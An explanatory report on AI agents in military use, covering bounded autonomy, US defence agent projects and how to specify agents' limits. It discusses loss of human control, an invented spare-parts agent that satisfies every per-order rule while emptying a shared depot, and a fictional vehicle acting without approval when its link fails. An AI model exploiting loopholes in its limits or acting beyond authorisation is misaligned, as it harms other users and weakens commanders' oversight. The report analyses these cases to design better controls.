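# Agentic AI in defence operations: bounded autonomy and human control

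## What makes an AI system an agent, and what is bounded autonomy?

An AI agent, or agentic system, is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by planning, using software tools and acting on the results, without a human directing each step. Earlier AI systems mostly answered questions or labelled images, and a person then acted on the output. An agent can also act itself, for example by querying a database, sending a message or changing a network setting. Armed forces have begun to give agents staff, supply and cyber work, and they want clear limits on what the agents can do. This arrangement is usually called bounded autonomy, which means freedom to choose and carry out actions within limits that people set in advance and can change or withdraw. Much of the vocabulary comes from an older debate about autonomous weapons, and it suits office software less well than missiles.

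### From language model to agent

Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that has learned from a great quantity of text to predict which words come next. Left to itself, such a model produces text and nothing else. It can explain how to check a fuel stock, but it has no connection to the fuel records. The scaffold supplies that connection: this is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a planning loop. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, puts the recipe briefly. A model is a set of learned numbers, a model wrapped in scaffolding is an agent, and agents under a human commander with a mission and an intent make up a unit. (His own unit is a hobby, run on a stack of computers in his basement.)

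The scaffold works in a cycle. The model writes out some reasoning and then a tool call, which is a request to outside software. The scaffold runs the request and returns the result, called an observation. The model reads the observation and everything before it, and the cycle starts again.

In an invented example of the cycle, a brigade logistics officer types an order to check whether a battalion has enough fuel for a three-day road move starting on Thursday, and to prepare a resupply request if it does not. The scaffold passes the order to the model with a list of four tools: a vehicle register, a stock database, a message archive and a request form.

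1. The model reasons that the need depends on the vehicles, and calls the register. The observation comes back: 40 armoured vehicles that burn 300 litres a day each, and 30 trucks that burn 100.
2. That makes 15,000 litres a day, or 45,000 for the move. The model calls the stock database and gets a figure of 38,000 litres, in an entry five days old.
3. The age of the entry changes the plan. The model searches the message archive for fuel issued since then, and finds a message that records 4,000 litres.
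4. The stock is therefore 34,000 litres and the shortfall 11,000. The model fills in the form for that amount, and the scaffold saves it as a draft.
5. The model judges the task complete and sends the officer a summary.

The model's reasoning about what it had just read led the agent to look in the message archive. Nobody had told it to, and no programmer had written a rule for old stock entries. Such reasoning makes agents useful, but it can also miss what the officer wanted. The officer may well have expected the battalion to arrive with a day's fuel in reserve. The order did not mention a reserve, so the agent calculated none, yet the draft looks complete. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026), a proposal for governing military agents, attributes this problem to the agent's cycle, in which each round of reasoning can change how the agent interprets the instruction before acting on it.

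### What earlier systems leave open

Military software has made choices without a human for a long time. The systems differ in how much their designers and operators settle beforehand.

| System | What people fix in advance | What the system settles by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Drone following waypoints | The route, the height, the speed, and what happens if the radio link fails | Small steering corrections that hold it to the route |
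| Image classifier | The list of labels and the training pictures | Which label fits a picture, and with what score; it takes no action |
| Cyber defence program trained by reinforcement learning | A menu of actions (isolate a computer, block an address, restore a server) and the reward | Which action on the menu to take next, given the state of the network |
| Language-model agent | A goal in words, a set of tools, permissions | What the goal requires, which steps to take in which order, when to change the plan, when the job is done |

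Of the systems here, the cyber defence program is the most similar to a language-model agent. It is trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards. The program plays many rounds in a simulated network, gains points when services stay up, loses them when an intruder gets through, and shifts towards the choices that score better. The trained program can respond to an attack with a sequence of actions that none of its designers foresaw. But if a commander wants to keep one radio link running even if that means losing the mail server, an engineer has to change the reward and retrain the program, or write an exception by hand. With a language-model agent, the commander can give the same instruction in a sentence.

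The most obvious capability that sets these agents apart is reading orders in ordinary language. This means they can misinterpret an instruction, which, as Sahoo remarks, a drone that follows waypoints cannot do. They can also replan. The fuel agent abandoned its first approach when it found an out-of-date figure, and it would have revised its plan if the officer had interrupted with a correction.

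Open-ended tool use also distinguishes an agent from a cyber defence program whose designers can list every action it will take. An agent with four tools can use them in sequences that nobody has listed, and if one tool lets it write and run code, the possible actions are practically unlimited.

An agent operating for hours differs from a drone flying a fixed route for the same time because the agent builds up a picture of the situation and bases later steps on its own earlier conclusions. After a day's work, it may be acting on a view of events that its operator has never seen. Agents can also divide a task among themselves and exchange findings in free text, whereas older networked systems exchange messages in a fixed format.

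Sahoo lists six such capabilities, counting the accumulated picture of the world as a separate one, and links each to a particular way of losing control. He finds that four of the six failures have no counterpart in traditional automation, while those from chained tool use and long operation have a limited or partial one. That seems about right, since agents do differ from older systems, but not as clearly in every capability.

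### Why autonomy is always bounded

Official definitions of autonomy do little to clarify what counts as an agent. The US Department of Defense (DoD), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, considers a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. NATO defines autonomy more generally, as a system's ability to work towards desired goals within programmed parameters and without outside intervention.

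Schraagen, in *Bounded Autonomy* (2024), reviews these and several academic definitions and finds them either too broad or too narrow. Under the DoD's definition, the Phalanx and Goalkeeper guns that defend warships against incoming missiles count as autonomous weapons, although engineers developed them in the 1970s without any AI. A much narrower framework by the engineer David Kaber requires three properties together: viability (the system can keep working in its environment), independence (it performs without help) and self-governance (it sets its own goals and strategy). Kaber concludes that no present system has all three outside known and static surroundings.

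Schraagen's solution borrows from the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that human rationality is always bounded. The mind is small compared with the problems it faces, so people build a simplified model of their situation and behave rationally with regard to that model. Schraagen argues that a machine's capacity for autonomy is likewise very limited compared with the variety of environments it would have to adapt to, and that it behaves autonomously only with regard to a simplified model of the world. Kaber's three requirements then become matters of degree. A system can be viable for a few functions and a short time, be independent within parameters that people fixed earlier, and pursue goals it received from someone else.

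He also distinguishes two layers of autonomy. Platform autonomy is what the machine does by itself after activation. Mission autonomy covers what the machine should do and within which constraints, and it belongs to people, often hundreds of them, who plan, design, test and approve over months. On this view, a guided missile and a loitering munition (a weapon that circles an area until it finds a target of a given type) belong to the same category, because people have restricted the missile to one target and the munition to a class of targets in an area.

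The philosopher Linda Eggert objects that even if humans control a system before activation, they may still need to control it afterwards. Schraagen accepts this and says that many systems let an operator intervene. But he holds that if a machine's behaviour departs from its constraints, testing should have revealed it, and that commanders should not use a machine that sets its own goals.

This is a fair answer for a weapon with programmed target parameters. It is weaker for a language-model agent, because part of the mission is typed in after testing, and no test team can try every possible instruction against every chain of tool calls. The agent also comes close to the limit Kaber describes. He accepts that AI can form subgoals but not the top-level goal, and the agent formed its own subgoal when it searched the message archive. Schraagen's concept still applies to such an agent, but more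 of the bounding has to happen while the agent is working.

### Words for human control

Controllability is the degree to which people can direct, correct and stop an agent with the effect they intend. An agent that acknowledges a correction but carries on much as before is not very controllable.

A "human in the loop" must approve an action before it happens, while a "human on the loop" watches and can intervene. In the fuel example, an officer in the loop signs the request before it leaves the brigade. If the officer is on the loop, the request goes out unless he stops it. When he is asleep or busy, the fuel is delayed under the first arrangement, and under the second the request goes out with the error in it.

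Meaningful human control is the broader demand, familiar from United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, that people's control over a system be real rather than nominal. Many states support it but have not agreed on what it means. Schraagen suggests asking what the control is over, who exercises it and to what end, and his answers imply that more human presence is not always better. A tired operator who must approve each action under time pressure, with too much information to absorb, is in the loop but may control very little. A very strict reading, under which the commander needs full awareness of the target area and the means to abort at any moment, would rule out whole classes of precision weapons and might lead to more civilian deaths. His argument concerns weapons, but the point about workload also applies to an officer with three hundred draft requests to sign.

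### Permissions and ability

How independently an agent acts depends on its capabilities and its permissions. With read-only access, the fuel agent can only advise. If it may also submit requests, it commits the depot's trucks, and with authority to divert convoys, the same model could take fuel from one unit to supply another. An agent with broad permissions but a weak model gets stuck early. If an engineer swaps in a stronger model, the agent can do more on its own under the same permissions, so limits that were adequate for the old model may need review.

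Permissions can also change during a task. Sahoo proposes scoring the quality of human control continuously and restricting the agent as the score falls. First the agent may take only reversible actions, then it needs authorisation for each one, and at the lowest scores it switches to a predefined safe behaviour. So far, Sahoo has demonstrated the scheme only on an invented mission with eight surveillance drones.

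Ability is easier to measure, at least for some kinds of work. The best-known measure is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates as it tests new models. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks and records how long they take, runs agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance is one half. In 2023 it was about four minutes. By August 2026, Nichols notes, the best agents had passed 16 hours, beyond which METR calls its measurements unreliable. The set has few tasks that long. When METR (2026) enlarged it in January, 31 of the 228 tasks took a human eight hours or more.

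The 16-hour figure measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. An agent also does not have an even chance of success on every task at its horizon. GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks of about that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons for 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes of human time. The step from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than the step from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

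A long horizon is also a poor predictor of how a model will do on any particular job. Nichols went through METR's raw results for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview and found that it solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, but failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved.

Agents seem to do worse on everyday work than on METR's test tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, up from 23% in March, and 35% of its four-to-eight-hour tasks. In one breakdown by type of work, success rates ranged from 25% for writing certain kinds of code to 79% for monitoring training runs. These are the company's own estimates and cover different tasks from METR's, so the two sets of figures are not exactly comparable. But the gap is in the direction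 METR would expect, because its tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, and it has found that agents do worse on messier work. METR's tasks also come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Its time horizon is therefore a better guide to what an agent might do on a computer network than to whether it can be trusted to manage a battalion's fuel supply.

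## What do armed forces use AI agents for?

Most of the AI agents that armed forces have deployed do office work. They draft reports, summarise notes and search regulations, and a person reads the result. Agents for planning and targeting are at an earlier stage. Some are prototypes, and others have started, but there is little public evidence of what they do from day to day. The fullest documentation is American, because the DoD has made agents a priority and publishes figures on their spread.

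### The DoD's agent projects

In its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, the DoD, writing as the Department of War (2026), told the whole department to become an "AI-first" force. Three of the strategy's seven "pace-setting projects" directly concern agents. Agent Network is for battle management and decision support, Enterprise Agents is for office work, and GenAI.mil gives staff access to commercial AI models, which they can now also use to build agents. Each project had six months to reach a first demonstration by its users. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) oversees the work. The DoD renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November but did not change its programmes, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

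Under the strategy, the CDAO must measure how fast the projects deploy their systems, how much people use them and how they affect missions. Later decisions about funding and which systems to drop depend mainly on use and effect. The strategy also treats "imperfect alignment" as a smaller risk than moving too slowly. Project leaders therefore have good reason to launch on time and report many users, which may affect the official numbers.

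| System | Latest public status | What the agents do | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil agents | In use | Draft, summarise, look up rules | Decide what to do with the output |
| Army Cyber Command's agents | In use, October 2026 | Analyse and defend networks | Check all the agents' work |
| Agent Network | Launched June 2026, extent of use not public | Scan intelligence and operational systems, propose options | Make every targeting decision |
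| Thunderforge | Prototype under test, January 2026 | Run simulations, compare courses of action | Choose the plan |
| Agentic Alerting | In development, January 2026 | Sort alerts, redirect sensors | Decide how to respond |
| Marine Corps agent network | On trial, November 2026 | Help small units that have lost contact with headquarters | Not public |
| Enterprise Agents | Announced | Office work, under a common playbook | Not public |

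### Office agents on GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 as a portal to Google's Gemini models for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. ChatGPT and Grok were added on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). All three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data. The DoD had also planned to add Anthropic's Claude, until a dispute with the company over contract terms.

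Google supplied the DoD with eight ready-made agents. They summarise meeting notes, draw up budgets and check proposed actions against the national defence strategy, according to *گوگل عاملهای هوش مصنوعی به پنتاگون میدهد*, the Iranian agency Mehr News' account of a report by the technology site Engadget. The agents work on unclassified networks. Emil Michael, the DoD's under secretary for research and engineering, said talks about extending them to classified networks would follow.

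Staff can also build their own agents, without writing code, using a tool called Agent Designer. They describe the task in ordinary language, connect data sources and can share the finished agent with a team. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* lists uses including after-action reports, memos based on images and apps that analyse financial data. At a training event in Hawaii in July, a naval officer typed that he needed help creating an agent to "create war", which the DoD later explained meant a Weekly Action Report (WAR). A photograph of his screen had caused some alarm online. The same visit produced more than 20 agents for sailors, according to Vesti.bg's *Гаф или реална заплаха*, a Bulgarian account of the episode. No agent in these examples places an order or changes a record by itself.

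GenAI.mil has grown quickly from its initial 80,000 users (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). On 14 May, the head of the CDAO told Congress that the total had passed 1.2 million (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). By 2 July it was almost 1.7 million (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). Graham reported on 24 September that the platform had had more than 2 million users in a single week (2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

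These figures do not all measure the same thing. Constantin describes the 1.5 million users of mid-June as daily users, but the number is probably a running total. ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* reports that just over 1.7 million people had ever opened the platform by the end of August, so 1.5 million daily users in June would mean that nearly everyone who had ever tried it was using it every day. The September figure implies some 300,000 newcomers in under four weeks, which is possible because ChatGPT and Grok had just arrived.

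The number of agents is harder to interpret. By May the platform had deployed over 60,000, according to Stanley. Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a later page paid for by Google, reports more than half a million custom agents, over 40,000 of them built in the first week. Many of these may not be agents in the sense used here. Stanley's examples are a tool that searches the US Code and one that gives guidance on the law of armed conflict, in place of static manuals. Both answer a question and leave a person to act, much as an ordinary chatbot does.

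He also told Congress that more than 30,000 people, or about one user in 40, had received training on the platform. Because people can share the agents they build, an office may well come to rely on one built by someone with no training.

Some teams report that agents save them a lot of time. The DoD's GenAI Task Force sends developers to work alongside units, and its leader, Captain Ryan Hetrick, said in November that one agent had cut a cyber task at the 101st Airborne Division from 100 hours to 15. Another had cut the time needed to write a short incident report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Both figures appear in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* and come from the people who built the agents. Hetrick gave no error rates, so nobody can tell how much of the saved time is spent checking the agents' work.

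Enterprise Agents, the project for office work, has far fewer public results. The CDAO describes it as a "playbook" for developing and deploying agents quickly and securely. In June the CDAO supported a four-day hackathon in San Diego to build software for this project and others. In testimony, Stanley credited GenAI.mil with the 60,000 agents and did not mention Enterprise Agents by name.

### Agent Network

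The DoD launched Agent Network on 25 June 2026, two weeks before the strategy's deadline for a first demonstration. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The CDAO leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The two contractors are Palantir and Lumbra. Palantir's software underlies the Maven Smart System, the DoD's main platform for battlefield data and targeting. Lumbra is a newcomer whose software coordinates agents.

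DoD officials say that Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. The agents still influence those decisions, because they sort through far more material than a commander could read and so determine which developments and options commanders see. Commanders can reject any option they are shown, but they are unlikely to notice when the agents have left one out.

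The January strategy also describes the project more broadly, as covering everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. The two descriptions are compatible if agents prepare the steps around a strike and a person authorises it, but the DoD has not published that much detail about how the work is divided. MeriTalk reports that the first uses will be in military decision-making and "predictive targeting". The DoD eventually wants units to draw agents from a common network instead of building their own.

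It is not yet clear how much Agent Network is being used. When the Department of War announced the launch, Stanley called the network "warfighting AI at operational scale", but the announcement gives no number of users and promises testing "throughout development and fielding". Stanley's best-known figures are for other systems. In May, before the launch, he told Congress that Maven and a data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. He did not attribute the strikes to agents.

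Some critics doubt that agents are ready for such work. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) quotes Vishal Sikka, a former executive of the software company SAP, who argued in 2025 that a language model performs only a limited amount of computation for each token (a word or part of a word), so it cannot be reliable on a task that needs more computation than its tokens allow. This objection is serious for a model that works alone but weaker for an agent, because a scaffold can pass the heavy calculation to ordinary software.

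### Thunderforge and the 36% claim

Thunderforge relies on this division of labour. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the DoD, announced the programme in March 2025 and gave the prototype contract to Scale AI, a company that builds AI applications and trains and tests models. The companies and officials involved told Breaking Defense (2025) that the aim was to automate many staff processes, help draft plans and wargame alternative courses of action.

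Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) gives a vendor's account of the problem. American joint planning has seven steps, and a plan for a whole theatre can take up to two years. In the fourth step, staff test possible courses of action in wargames and simulations. The DoD owns hundreds of simulation models, but they need specialist operators, can take days to run and produce output that is hard to interpret. In a crisis, this modelling is often the first thing staffs skip.

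Thunderforge lets a planner ask a question in ordinary language, such as whether a force could hold a port if its main fuel route closed. Agents turn the question into calls to simulation software. One of the first models connected to the system is SAFE-SiM, a DoD simulation that covers operations from the seabed to space. The agents read the results and write a report, and they can start further runs with different assumptions. The planner compares the resulting courses of action, and the commander chooses one.

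The calculations come from models that the DoD has already validated, which is an advantage over asking a language model to guess how a battle would go. But an agent can still set up the wrong simulation. If it assumes that the port has two fuel routes when there is only one, the model will produce precise results for the wrong scenario. Until now, a specialist would have set up the run and might have noticed the mistake. Scale AI expects these specialists to move on to harder problems, which would free their time but also remove a check on the setup.

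In January 2026 Thunderforge was a prototype under test at the Pacific and European commands. The company said that plans that update themselves from live sensor data were "not yet a capability". Scale AI promised when it announced the contract that the agents would always work under human oversight. The 2026 paper argues for less direct human control, with commanders moving from in the loop to on the loop, and adds that some systems may need full autonomy for extended periods where an enemy jams communications.

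Thunderforge is also claimed to have helped planning teams finish mission analysis 36% faster. Mission analysis is the early stage of planning, in which a staff works out what its orders require. Scale AI's own case study of the system neither gives this figure nor describes a timed test. To judge the claim, readers would need to know how many teams were tested, what task they did, what group they were compared with and how good their work was. Until DIU or one of the two commands publishes those details, the figure is best left out of any assessment of Thunderforge.

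A more informative test of mission analysis, using different software, took place at the US Army's Command and General Staff College. The experiment, described in Small Wars Journal (2026), compared a traditional human staff with one that used agents built on a Palantir platform. The organisers wanted to know whether AI could match the quality of a human staff's products, and whether AI personas could stand in for missing specialists. The agents did well on speed and written products, but the organisers concluded that they still needed human oversight. This suggests that agents can speed up staff work, though a college exercise cannot show how they would perform in a wartime headquarters.

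Scale AI is also developing Agentic Alerting, which gives agents more freedom to act. Agents monitor sensor feeds, and an agent that detects something unusual can direct a camera or drone to take a closer look without human approval. People decide how to respond to any threat. Redirecting a camera is easy to undo, but the camera stops covering its original area in the meantime.

### Agents and drones

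News reports often group AI agents with autonomous drones, although the technology is usually different. A drone with onboard autonomy steers itself or recognises targets with software trained for that purpose. MIT Lincoln Laboratory is working on a case that involves both. Its assistant, ARCADE, helps US Air Force crews review missions that human pilots fly with autonomous aircraft. Onboard software flies those autonomous aircraft, and the agent analyses the mission afterwards. The laboratory is also studying agents that draft flight plans for drones, a job that trained experts do now.

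The Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's auditor, reviewed ten military and intelligence AI projects. According to Report's *Pentaqon süni intellekti zirehli texnikaya və dəniz dronlarına inteqrasiya etməyi planlaşdırır* (2026), an Azerbaijani summary of the review, the military's main priority is automatic target recognition, for example on armoured vehicles and naval drones. Two of the other projects use agents. Cyber Command is developing a system for cyber operations with Johns Hopkins University, and the Marine Corps is testing a network of agents for battalions and smaller units that have lost contact with higher command and so cannot ask it to check an agent's advice.

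### Outside the United States

The clearest official link between American agent work and allied forces is US European Command. Stanley told Congress that his office and the command are developing an "Agentic Warfighting" initiative to support decisions and automate processes. The two have also built a shared digital environment that the US, NATO and the EU use to coordinate aid and training for Ukraine. This environment holds data and lets people work together. It is not an agent, although agents could later run on it. Official accounts of language-model agents in service with British, Australian and Ukrainian forces are hard to find.

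According to Scale AI, China is developing AI for battle planning, including what Chinese military writing calls a "command brain". The company describes experiments in wargaming, logistics and intelligence analysis based on models such as DeepSeek, but considers many Chinese systems immature. Scale AI has an obvious interest in persuading the DoD that a rival is close behind. Its figure of 81 projects that deployed language models in the first half of 2024 covers Chinese government applications in general. None of this evidence shows that the Chinese armed forces have fielded an AI agent.

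### What the public record does not show

DoD officials publish counts of users and agents, but Stanley's testimony and the announcement of Agent Network don't include error rates, how often commanders reject an agent's options, or how many of the half million custom agents are still in use. The closest thing to a public statement on reliability comes from the commander of Army Cyber Command. He said that people check all the agents' work, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), and that so far none of the agents had strayed, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. He did not say how many tasks they had done or what would count as straying.

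Withdrawn systems are equally hard to trace. Under the January strategy, the DoD should drop systems that score badly on use and effect, but officials have not published which agents they have retired or why. The department itself may not have some of this information. An intelligence security official told Defense One that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

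## How are an agent's limits specified?

People write an agent's limits either in the language of military orders, which explains a purpose and leaves the reader to work out the details, or as exact rules that software can check, such as a maximum sum per purchase. Most agents need both, because each can express something the other leaves out.

### What a specification has to cover

Schraagen's test for bounded autonomy is whether people have ordered the machine what to do "in terms of tasks, conditions, and constraints". For an agent that works for days with several tools, a complete specification has to fix the following:

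- the goal
- the tools and data the agent may use
- the area or network it may work in
- how long it may work
- how much it may spend, or what effects it may cause
- when it must stop, and when it must ask
- what it does if communications fail
- who may change any of these limits

Some of these limits are familiar. DoD Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons, limits an engagement to a time and area that match the commander's intentions. Nichols points out that military orders also set abort criteria and escalation thresholds in advance. The last two items on the list are easier to forget because they hardly matter until something goes wrong.

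In an invented example, a brigade has an agent order spare parts during a 72-hour exercise. Its supply officer writes these limits:

| Item | Limit for the spare-parts agent (invented) |
|---|---|
| Goal | Keep the brigade's vehicles running by replacing parts that are broken or likely to run out |
| Tools and data | Repair records, parts catalogue and ordering system; no personnel or operational files |
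| Area or network | The brigade's own vehicles; the unclassified supply network |
| Time | 72 hours, from noon on Monday |
| Spending | At most $5,000 an order and $50,000 a day, from approved suppliers |
| Stop | At the end of the 72 hours, or when the supply officer says so |
| Ask | Before any order over the limit, or if no approved supplier has the part |
| Communications failure | Place no new orders; list what the brigade needs until the link returns |
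| Changes | The supply officer may tighten a limit; only the brigade commander may loosen one; the agent may change none |

Even a numerical limit can be ambiguous in a way that the officer who wrote it may not have noticed. An agent allowed to spend $50,000 a day might operate from noon on Monday to noon on Thursday, a period of 72 hours that touches four calendar dates. It could spend $200,000 if the daily total resets at midnight, but only $150,000 if the limit applies to any 24-hour period.

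The rule for lost communications needs more thought, since no single rule suits every task. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) describe a fictional uncrewed vehicle carrying an unconscious soldier to surgery. The commander chooses a partly covered route and tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed. If leaving the route would add more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle's orders are to "notify me with a recommendation". A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle reports this, but its message does not get through at first, so it takes the detour without approval. The commander approves once the message arrives.

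Hepworth and colleagues present this as a success for the commander's intent, and the vehicle's choice was probably right. But the order did not specify whether the vehicle had to wait for a reply, or what it should do if no reply could come, so the vehicle decided both at a time when nobody could correct it.

Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point in June 2026, recommends the opposite default. Before a high-stakes action, the system should pause for a limited time and abort if it has no authorisation by then. That makes sense for a missile strike, but waiting could be fatal for a wounded soldier. For the spare-parts agent, a few hours without new orders will usually do little harm. The person who writes the specification therefore has to decide whether a wrong action or a late one would be worse for the task.

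### Ten orders of $4,900

The spare-parts agent can obey every limit in the table and still cause serious trouble. Suppose an approved supplier is a depot that serves four brigades and has 140 alternators in stock at $350 each. Repair records show that old alternators are failing in the heat. The agent orders 14 replacements for $4,900, then places nine more orders of the same size later that day, using up the depot's entire stock.

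Each order is below $5,000, the $49,000 total is below the daily cap, and the supplier is on the list. The depot now has no alternators, and the other three brigades will not learn this until their vehicles break down. Nothing has malfunctioned, since the agent's goal was to replace parts likely to run out, and a large stock of alternators serves that goal well.

One fault is in the order limit. The officer presumably wanted a person to review large purchases, and a single order for 140 alternators would have gone to a person. Ten small orders did not, because the software compared each one with $5,000 and never added up the orders for the same part. Oktenli notes more generally that a control that checks each action separately misses harm that comes from the sequence. A cumulative limit would help, such as 20 alternators in 72 hours unless the supply officer agrees to more.

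The other fault is that every cap is in dollars, but the brigades share a stock of parts. A limit on each brigade does not solve this, because if all four run such agents and each agent may take up to a quarter of the stock, they can still empty the depot without breaking a rule. The limit has to apply to the depot. Its manager could require approval for any brigade's order that would take the stock below 40 alternators. A brigade's supply officer cannot impose that rule alone, because the brigade does not manage the depot.

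Cumulative limits can also cover consequences other than purchases. An irreversibility budget, for instance, caps the total hard-to-undo effects an agent may cause before a person must authorise more.

### What gets lost between intent and rules

An experienced supply sergeant would probably have left some alternators for the others without being told. Armed forces rely on this kind of judgement. Australian doctrine, which Hepworth and colleagues quote, defines commander's intent as a "clear and concise expression of the operation's purpose, method and end state". Orders in this style set out what a subordinate should achieve and let the subordinate decide how. Rules of engagement, which govern when forces may use force, also depend on judgement, because someone has to decide, for example, whether an approaching driver is hostile or lost.

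The DoD would like to direct machines in much the same way. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) cites a $100 million prize that the Defense Innovation Unit announced in January for software that coordinates autonomous vehicles. The unit wants people to command the vehicles through "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities".

Freestone's paper for the Australian Army Research Centre, *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, explains why it is difficult to specify an agent's limits in ordinary language. In a programming language, each expression has one meaning, and the programmer has to supply everything the computer needs. Ordinary language is ambiguous, and listeners fill the gaps from context. Freestone gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a flight "next Wednesday, some time around 7". It is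 unclear which Wednesday the user means or how far from seven is acceptable. The agent still has to enter one date and one time in the booking form, and the completed form doesn't record that the request was ambiguous.

Armies have long tried to make orders less ambiguous by using standard formats and having radio operators read messages back to the sender. These measures help, but they assume that the people involved share a language, training and much unspoken knowledge. A commander may never state the intent to avoid casualties, for instance, because everyone takes it for granted. Freestone argues that neither a person nor a machine can recover such an intent from the words of the order alone. He concludes that language models and agents are suitable for low-stakes work such as summarising, but not for tasks that demand high trust or autonomous decisions.

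Turning intent into exact rules also loses the reason for the rule. The $5,000 limit is meant to have a person review large purchases, but the software has only the number. It will hold up a $5,100 gearbox for an ambulance while letting the ten alternator orders through. A rule is written for the cases its author thought of, but it still applies where the author would have wanted an exception.

A numbered rule can still be inexact. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) contains ten rules of engagement, each with an identifier and a priority, for a language model that makes decisions at a security checkpoint. One forbids pursuit beyond the checkpoint's perimeter without authorisation, and software can test that by comparing a position with a line on a map. Another forbids force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent. No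 sensor measures hostile intent, so this rule requires judgement, and the framework uses a second language model to check the first model's decisions. A third rule requires the model to switch to defensive monitoring if somebody's intent is ambiguous, which only works if the model recognises the ambiguity. The set also specifies that the operator's instructions cannot override the safety rules, a point that specifications often omit.

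Elise Annett and James Giordano, researchers at the US National Defense University, want to express intent mathematically by building the commander's preferences into the software as constraints and weights. In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), they argue that human approval of a strike comes too late, because software has by then positioned forces and ranked targets, and that requiring approval at every step would be too slow.

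Their model divides an agent's behaviour into low and high frequencies, as if it were a sound. The low frequencies represent things that change slowly, such as intent and policy, and the high ones represent quick reactions to local events. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens or weakens each frequency in the agent's activity, A(f), to produce its governed behaviour, S(f). In the alternator case, W(f) might weaken the quick reaction to each new breakdown and preserve the slower aim of keeping all four brigades supplied.

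The argument about late approval is sound, but the model is only a sketch. Annett and Giordano give no method for turning a sentence of intent into W(f) and report no test of the model. Their text defines S(f) as the resulting behaviour, but a caption defines it as "supervisory constraints". Someone would still have to decide how much weight the other brigades deserve, which is the judgement the officer forgot to make.

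A simpler precaution is the back brief, in which a subordinate repeats an order in his own words before starting, as the vehicle does in Hepworth and colleagues' story. If the spare-parts agent had been required to give one and list its planned purchases, the officer might have noticed the 140 alternators. However, a back brief covers only the initial plan, and agents revise their plans.

### Grades of autonomy

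Officers also have to decide how much the agent may do before it involves a person. Engineers have graded machine autonomy in this way for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating agents built in-house, traces the practice to a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea machines. Similar levels for driving automation now underpin regulation.

The scheme uses a newer scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which grades an agent by the role left to its user. The right-hand column shows how the scale applies to the invented agent.

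| Level | User's role | The spare-parts agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The officer plans the purchases; the agent looks up parts on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Officer and agent divide the list, and the officer can take over any order |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and buys, and asks the officer about priorities |
| 4 | Approver | The agent buys alone, except in cases where it needs the officer's approval |
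| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the officer can read the log and switch it off |

The agent in the example works at level 4. Feng and colleagues stress that the level is a design choice, separate from the agent's ability. A very capable agent can work at level 1 if its developers make it wait for instructions, and a weak one can run at level 5 if the task is narrow enough.

An order that says only "level 3" can mislead because several scales are in use. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and measures, includes a scale by Morris and colleagues on which the AI is a "consultant" at level 2 and takes part only when a person calls on it. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the consultant, at level 3, and the agent leads the work. A specification should therefore name its scale or, better, spell out what the agent may do without asking.

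One grade for the whole agent is also rather crude, because its actions carry different risks. Oktenli would let a system gather more sensor data or reposition itself freely, but require a person to authorise a strike that might do irreversible harm near protected civilian infrastructure. For each proposed action, the system would act, hand over to a person, hold or abort.

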